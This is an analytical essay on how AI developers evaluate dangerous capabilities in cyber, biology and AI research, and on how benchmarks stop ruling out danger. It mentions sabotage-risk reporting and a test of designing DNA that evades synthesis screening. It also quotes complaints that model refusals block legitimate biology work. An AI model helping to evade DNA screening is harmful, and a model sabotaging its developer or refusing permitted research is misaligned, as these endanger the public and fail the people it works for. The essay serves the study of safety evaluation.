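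They also used a small inability argument to explain why they released their code, writing that current agents can't complete difficult tasks, which "limits the risk they pose". They didn't claim that this would last, and warned that agents might soon far outperform existing hacking tools. But they also intended the benchmark to stay relevant "for years to come", partly by adding new tasks. Less than two years later, Claude Mythos Preview solved on its first attempt every task Anthropic gave it, according to *Section 3* of an outside summary of that model's system card. Anthropic left out five of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints.

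Models were already beating people on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) when it appeared. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions about practical laboratory problems, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that 172 of them need images. The report also notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

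Virologists can know their field well and still score the experts' 22.1%, because each question has 4 to 10 statements and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). If a question has five statements and someone judges each correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, their chance of getting the question right is $p^5$, which is 22% at $p = 0.74$ and 59% at $p = 0.90$. A fairly modest advantage on single statements can therefore more than double the score, much as steady progress on single steps could raise a MATH score quickly.

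Anthropic counts a VCT score as notable if it reaches the expert average. By that standard, the test could never have supported an argument that the leading models lacked the ability, because the best one already outscored nearly all the virologists in 2025. Readers who took the low expert average as a sign that machines couldn't answer the questions made the same mistake as with GPQA.

The AI research tests more gradually lost their value for ruling out danger. The best model score on RE-Bench passed the human score during 2025. Anthropic reports that its recent models have passed the highest human scores on many of its own automated research tasks. Anthropic wants to know whether a model could do the jobs of its research staff, and comparing models with experts on short tasks turned out to be a poor way to tell.

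### When the tests stopped ruling out danger

The change at Anthropic came first in biology. In May 2025 the company said it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, and gave the model stricter protections. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note that this decision was based partly on trials in which the model gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons.

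On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research. But it repeated a warning from the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and said the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. It therefore began publishing separate reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

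Two weeks later, Anthropic adopted a policy that put less emphasis on whether a model crossed a line and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2* of the same outside summary. By September it had stopped running the automated research tasks, and didn't run them for Mythos 5.1. It still judged that model to be below the threshold because the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones, and because it saw no sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress attributable to AI.

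That is still an inability argument, but it now relies on observations of real work. These are better evidence on whether the test covers the steps that matter, because this work is what Anthropic fears a model could automate. But they are harder for outsiders to check, because the company removed many of its measurements of research speed from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. The conclusion may not hold for long, because the company has told investors that it may imminently meet the threshold.

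In biology, Anthropic no longer tries to show that its strongest models are below the CB-1 threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks in virology, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. The company says it's hard to be fully confident that a model has crossed the threshold, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as though it has and applies the corresponding protections.

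Mythos 5.1 did fail one biological test, which asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening of companies that sell synthetic DNA. It met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens, and even low concern would have required all 10. Anthropic isn't much reassured by this result and plans to drop the test, because the automatic marking may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't. The problem here is with the first premise, that the test covers what matters, rather than with saturation.

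For CB-2, Anthropic still relies on an inability argument. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 rarely has original ideas, judges strategy poorly, misreports some findings from the literature and makes overconfident plans. The argument combines this difficulty claim about the model with a requirement claim about the task, that developing a new weapon takes the originality and judgement of a rare expert. In the expert exercises, biologists gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4, and nobody gave it a 4.

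Automated tests are less reassuring about CB-2. In one, the test-taker studies measurements of RNA sequences whose purpose is unknown, predicts the results for other sequences and designs better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 matches the top performers in that market. It calls the test "necessary but insufficient", meaning that a model would need this ability, among others, to be dangerous in this way. If Mythos 5.1 had failed, the result could therefore have supported an inability argument, but passing doesn't show that it has reached CB-2.

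An exercise with five teams also gives some reason for doubt. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to show how much expertise the model can replace, and the specialists were not world-leading. Still, the result counts somewhat against an argument that depends on expertise staying scarce. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out how much the company's conclusion depends on tests that need a lot of human work.

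OpenAI reached a similar point in cybersecurity in August 2026. To count as Critical, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. After a few days of tests on Astra, a model still in development, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra reaches the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions throughout training and testing.

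OpenAI acted because its tests could no longer rule out that Astra could do these things, though it had not shown that Astra could. The announcement also shows how quickly the fourth premise can fail, since OpenAI went from clearly rating one generation of models High to being unsure whether the next was Critical.

### Novices in the laboratory

High scores on written questions can instead overstate how dangerous a model is. A model that beats virologists on the VCT may still be of little use to a beginner doing lab work. Researchers have now tested this in controlled studies, both at a computer and in a laboratory.

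Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on work that people can do at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered difficult biology questions, sometimes with only the internet and sometimes with language models as well. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, each typically did one longer coding or design task, either with or without models. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than when a novice used them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the most out of them.

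The laboratory results were much less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The study used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

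| Result | Internet only (76 people) | With language models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. When Hong, Kleinman and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

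Part of the gap between 4.2 and 1.4 comes from the tasks, so the ratio between them shouldn't be taken literally. But both studies used models from mid-2025, and the trial offers some reasons why the models helped less. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't easily spot these errors. About 40% of the people with language models never uploaded a photo of their work for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

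The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its participants were ordinary beginners, whereas a determined group might include a trained biologist and use better software. The trial also made the work easier than in reality by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the process into separate tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now well over a year old.

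The trial also showed that experts can misjudge a task's difficulty in either direction, even when humans are attempting it. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks, and both figures were much too high. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

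These results make written tests more useful for ruling out danger than for showing that it exists. If useful laboratory advice requires the knowledge that a test measures, a model that fails the test can't help much. Only a study of people using the model can show whether one that passes is able to help. But such a study can be out of date by the time it is published. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and developers had already released newer models when its results appeared in February 2026.

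### Safety margins and retesting

Developers know that a model may improve between tests, so they leave a margin, retest at intervals, or do both. Few quantify the margin.

| Safeguard | Stated size |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Sixfold scaling buffer, tests every 3 months |
| Anthropic's revision of October 2024 | Tests every 6 months |
| Anthropic's policy of July 2026 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus extra analyses |
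| Google's framework of April 2026 | Alert thresholds below each critical level, no number given |
| Goemans and colleagues' template | Conservative passing scores, no number given |

A sixfold buffer means that a model cleared by the tests should stay below the danger level even if scaled up sixfold. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't make such predictions confidently with current techniques. It relied on rough estimates instead, and thought the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly. In the same revision it extended the testing interval, after finishing one round of tests three days late, arguing that rushed testers are worse at drawing out a model's abilities.

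The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* give an idea of how long such a buffer would last. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and a gain of 0.168 units was worth multiplying training compute by $e$. A year of progress was therefore worth a factor of

$$e^{0.55/0.168} \approx 26.$$

At that pace, models use up a sixfold buffer in about six and a half months. Three months of progress is a factor of 2.3, which leaves a reasonable margin, but six months is a factor of 5.1, and a better harness or one unusually large improvement could use up the little that remains. These figures describe average progress on general benchmarks, and a particular dangerous ability may improve much faster. The best score on Cybench more than doubled in 2025.

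Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed a release if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which left the required distance to judgement. It also allowed release above a threshold once the required protections were in place. The 2026 policy adds occasions for review. Besides its regular reports, the company must publish a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, it must publish one within 30 days.

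Google sets its alert thresholds so that a model should not reach a critical level between full assessments without first triggering an alert. The company may test more often, or move the thresholds, if progress speeds up. It may also update a threshold after a model triggers it, if further study shows the model is still far from the critical level. Raising a threshold is sensible when the original was too cautious, but a company that keeps raising its thresholds as models reach them will end up with no safety margin.

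Retesting helps only if the developer can act on the result. Goemans and colleagues point out that a company can't withdraw a model once anyone can download and copy it, so the safety case for such a model has to cover a longer period. They note that companies have strong commercial incentives not to shut down even the models that run on their own computers.

Anthropic avoided part of this problem with Mythos 5.1. It concluded that the model was below CB-2 but still restricted access to some advanced biology, as it had for Mythos 5. Those restrictions will already be in place if the company's judgement about the model's originality is wrong or stops being true before the next report.

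## How much weight evaluators should give such claims

After a model fails a dangerous task, an evaluator has to decide when to test again. If the people who built the test wrote that passing it will take new ideas, the evaluator can treat that claim as evidence, like a test result, and calculate how much longer it justifies waiting.

### What a claim is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of the tasks current models fail stay unsolved for more than three years, and that authors write "new ideas needed" about 80% of those tasks and 60% of the rest. Out of 1,000 tasks that current models fail, authors make the claim about 200 of the 250 that stay unsolved that long and 450 of the other 750. Of the 650 tasks with the claim, 200 stay unsolved that long, so the claim raises the estimate from 25% to about 31%.

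In general, the claim multiplies the odds that a task will last by a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{task lasts})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{task does not last})}.$$

Here the ratio is 80/60, or 1.33. It would have to be 3 for a benchmark to be as likely to last as not. An author who makes the same claim about every benchmark has a ratio of 1, so the evaluator learns nothing from the claim, even when it turns out to be right.

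With these numbers, evaluators learn more when authors don't make the claim than when they do. The claim is missing for 50 of the lasting tasks and 300 of the others, so a task without it has only a 14% chance of lasting.

Nobody has measured the real percentages, but authors' incentive to make their tests look hard pushes the ratio towards 1.

### From lifetimes to a retesting date

If models are equally likely to solve a task in every month that it remains unsolved, and its median lifetime is $m$ months, the chance that they solve it within $t$ months is

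$$p(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}.$$

| Median lifetime (illustrative) | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| 12 months | 16% | 29% | 50% |

The evaluator should retest when this chance, multiplied by the cost of missing the ability, exceeds the cost of testing. If a miss would cost ten times as much as a test, the evaluator should retest when the chance reaches 10%. That takes 3.6 months with a median of 24 months and 1.8 months with a median of 12.

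The author's claim justifies waiting about two weeks longer before retesting. It raises the chance of lasting three years from 25% to 31%, which, at a constant rate, raises the median lifetime from 18 months to about 21 months. Under the same rule, the retesting date moves from 2.7 months to 3.2 months.

For the worst harms, the loss from a miss may be far more than ten times the expense of a test. If it is a thousand times the expense and the median is 24 months, the rule calls for a new test every day. Nobody can run an eight-week laboratory trial every day, but a developer can run inexpensive automated tests almost continuously and start the expensive tests when the automated scores change.

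The rule assumes that a test will find the ability if it is there. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when tests are less reliable. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a system is. If the system's true level is $y$, the threshold is $y^*$ and the tests have sensitivity $r(u)$ at level $u$, the chance of noticing that the system has crossed the threshold is

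$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right).$$

With a constant sensitivity of 1, testers have a 39% chance of noticing that a system has crossed the threshold when it is half a unit past it, and an 86% chance when it is two units past. They therefore tend to notice late, and a gap in the tests just above the threshold lengthens the delay. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate of what systems can do and tests for more severe dangers.

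In this model, a test never detects an ability the system lacks, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. That assumption is fair when the task is to break into a practice computer, but less safe for written biology questions, where a high score may not mean the system can help a beginner in a laboratory.

### When the rate is not constant

A constant rate implies that a task's history is irrelevant, so a task that has gone unsolved for two years is as likely to be solved next month as a new one. This is clearly wrong if the best score has climbed from 5% to 60% in the past year. In that case, the evaluator should extend the trend in scores.

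The chance also jumps when a developer releases a new model or a better harness, as it did for the ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026. A fixed schedule should therefore come with extra tests for each new model. Extra tests alone aren't enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework at only 10% for testing frequency, partly because the company's tests depend on someone noticing an improvement. By then, the improvement may be too large for the company's protections.

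Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. This suggests that an unsolved benchmark becomes less likely to be solved in any given year as it ages. At a constant rate, at least 75% of the older group would have been saturated, even if every benchmark in the younger group had been a full two years old. One likely reason is that models solve the easier benchmarks first, leaving the harder ones. Researchers also stop using some benchmarks once models solve them, so the old ones still in use are not typical. A task that has remained unsolved through several generations of models deserves a longer estimate of the time to a solution than a new one, unless progress is speeding up.

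Tasks also tend to be solved around the same time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits curves to the best score so far on each major benchmark from 2020 to 2025 and finds them all rising over the same years. A best-so-far score can't go down, so the rise itself is expected, but the shared timing matters for safety. Suppose a developer relies on five tests, each with a 16% chance of being solved within six months. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five are solved in that time is about 0.01%. If one new training method would solve all of them, the probability could be close to 16%.

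### Which grounds have fared best

Some of the reasons authors give for their claims have proved more reliable than others. This ranking, from best to worst, is a judgement based on a small number of well-known cases.

| Ground for the claim | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in the best score by any method, with a date | FrontierMath in 2025: forecast 40%, result 40.7% | MATH in 2022: forecast 12.7%, result 50.3% |
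| Scaling curve for one method, extended a short way | MATH: within two points for PaLM | LAMBADA: authors dismissed a curve that was still rising |
| Existing methods fail on unfamiliar puzzles | ARC-AGI-1: lasted five years | ARC-AGI-3: lasted just over five months |
| What people need to know to do the task | Winograd schemas: hard for seven years | Winograd schemas: a pass did not show common sense |
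| How hard experts find the task | FrontierMath: early models did worse on the hardest tier | FrontierMath: the hardest tier fell almost completely within about 15 months |
| Low scores on items or tasks chosen for being hard for models | AI2 Reasoning Challenge: later methods were needed | SuperGLUE: larger models closed most of the gap |

Of the top two grounds, the trend in the best scores is more useful to an evaluator than a scaling curve. A scaling curve can show that one method won't be enough, but people attempting a benchmark can use any method that works. A curve should also rank lower when authors extrapolate it far beyond their data, so the estimate of $10^{35}$ parameters for MATH would rank at the bottom.

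Claims based on items chosen because models failed them deserve the least weight. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that the same method could make a careful person look incompetent. People legitimately disagree about some questions, so someone could build a test only from questions on which that person disagrees with the majority, and that person would score zero.

### What would make a claim worth more

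An author could write something much more useful than "new ideas needed". For example:

> We tested the best models of 2024, 2025 and 2026 in their developers' own harnesses and two others, after training each on 500 practice problems. The best scores were 3%, 5% and 6%. We think there is an 80% chance that no system will score above 50% before 2030. We would count a training method as new only if nobody had published it by today, and we would not count new data.

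The date lets other people score the forecast, and evaluators can use an author's scored record to estimate a likelihood ratio for the author's claims. The definition of "new method" prevents the author from later calling whatever works a new idea.

Testers are less likely to underestimate models if they use practice problems and several harnesses. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked what the lab should do next. The best two met about 41% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge, so the low scores partly reflected a failure to use it. Someone who could supply the hint would get better results from the same agents. Each agent also ran only once per task, in one harness.

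Results from several generations of models show whether a failure is persisting or disappearing. They are more useful when authors report hard and easy questions separately. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test questions no longer distinguish between models and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. An average over all the questions would understate those gains.

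Suppose, again for illustration, that authors who meet these conditions make the claim for 60% of lasting tasks and 15% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and the claim raises a task's chance of lasting three years from 25% to 57%. Under the earlier retesting rule, the evaluator could wait almost seven months before retesting, instead of a little over three with the ordinary claim.

### The harm in understating and overstating

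Bowman argues more broadly that understating what models can do is harmful in itself. He made this argument two years after he and his colleagues published SuperGLUE, whose forecast had been too cautious.

He shows that the problem was common in research on language models. In a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference, five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. Anyone reading widely would have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. In one case, a 2017 study altered reading-comprehension questions in a way that fooled models but not people, and the best system's score fell from 81 to 39. A 2019 model scored 69 on the same altered questions, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as though it described current systems.

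Bowman expects two kinds of harm from understating what models can do. Companies that can see a system working well will stop trusting researchers who say it can't understand language, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Governments and researchers will also prepare too late for systems that are more capable than they expect. His examples show that researchers understated what models could do, but he gives no case of a company that stopped listening for this reason. The second harm is easier to believe in, because a safety plan based on an outdated test result will be designed for a less capable model than the one it has to protect against.

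He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether much better models exist, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. An evaluator can ask the same questions about any benchmark cited in a safety case.

The reply is that overstating also does harm, and Bowman accepts much of this. He writes that hype can encourage reckless use of AI systems, and that if fears about advanced AI are mistaken, correcting them could free resources and prevent regulation from blocking useful work.

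Some of these drawbacks are already visible in biology. *BioTIER* (2026) warns that broad safety filters may block legitimate scientific questions. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes a bioengineer who describes his daily experience with the leading models as "one of frustration". LatchBio sells software to biologists and has an interest in fewer refusals, but refusals do hinder researchers without improving safety if the restricted model couldn't have helped an attacker anyway.

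Overstatement can also damage trust. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked people to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with language models to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. In the trial, 5.2% did. An official who acted on the virologists' figure would have some reason to discount their next warning.

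Biologists do not overestimate AI on every task. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most experts and superforecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. People underestimated AI on this written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory, so raising every estimate of AI's abilities would correct one error and worsen the other.

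Evaluators can be cautious without overstating anything. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss 20 times as large as the burden of the safeguards that would prevent it. The safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, so an evaluator who thinks the chance is 10% can report 10% and still recommend them. The caution then comes from the size of the possible loss, which other people can see and dispute, rather than from an inflated estimate of the model's ability.

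### Whether dangerous tasks are different

Most of the benchmarks in this record consist of questions, puzzles or code. They may be a poor guide to dangerous tasks, which may require physical skill, secret information or data that hardly anyone has. If so, AI systems may take much longer to learn to do dangerous tasks than they took to solve the benchmarks.

The most familiar version of the objection concerns physical skill, and the trial with novices seems to support it. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports a similar pattern among working scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

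A later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggests that part of the trial's result had little to do with laboratory skill. They went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one task, assembling DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people with language models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and the success rate among them was 41%.

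Choosing the materials is a computer task, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. The 41% may be too high for beginners in general, since those who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory. The physical obstacle is real, since 17 of the 29 still failed, but it is smaller than the trial's headline result suggested.

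In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that an unsupervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that people worried about misuse rely too much on basic manual skill as a barrier. These claims are based on the judgement of experienced scientists rather than an experiment, though they fit the trial's unexpectedly high success rate at growing cells.

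Machines can also do some of the physical work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every agent they tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks, including writing code for a laboratory robot. When they ran scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot, the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

Secrecy makes the record harder to assess. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that little is known about the quality of most biorisk evaluations other than the publicly described benchmarks. It also says that those benchmarks have all saturated rapidly, including the ones built to capture practical laboratory skills. "All" is too strong, since *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the best models at around 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Still, the public tests that come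 closest to measuring the danger have not stayed hard for unusually long. A task that depends on secret information could stay hard for longer, because models can't learn what developers don't have, but an attacker who has the information can put it in the prompt.

The objection is strongest when training data is scarce. Models came to do well on many benchmarks after developers trained them on large amounts of similar material, which is difficult to collect when each example takes weeks of laboratory work. Liu and colleagues found that agents did well on tasks that drew on published knowledge and less well on one that needed new reasoning about biological data. The laboratory decisions in *LabBench* came from records unlikely to be on the open internet, and the best agents failed most of the criteria. An evaluator has good reason to expect such tasks to stay difficult for longer than a mathematics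 benchmark, but the one-sentence hints are a reason not to assume that missing data explains every failure.

Evaluators should estimate each part of a dangerous task separately. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a task has a computer-based part with a median lifetime of 12 months and a laboratory part with a median lifetime of 48 months. If progress on the two is independent, the chance that AI can help a beginner through both within a year is 50% × 16%, or about 8%. If the attacker already has someone with laboratory training, only the computer-based part matters, and the chance is 50%.
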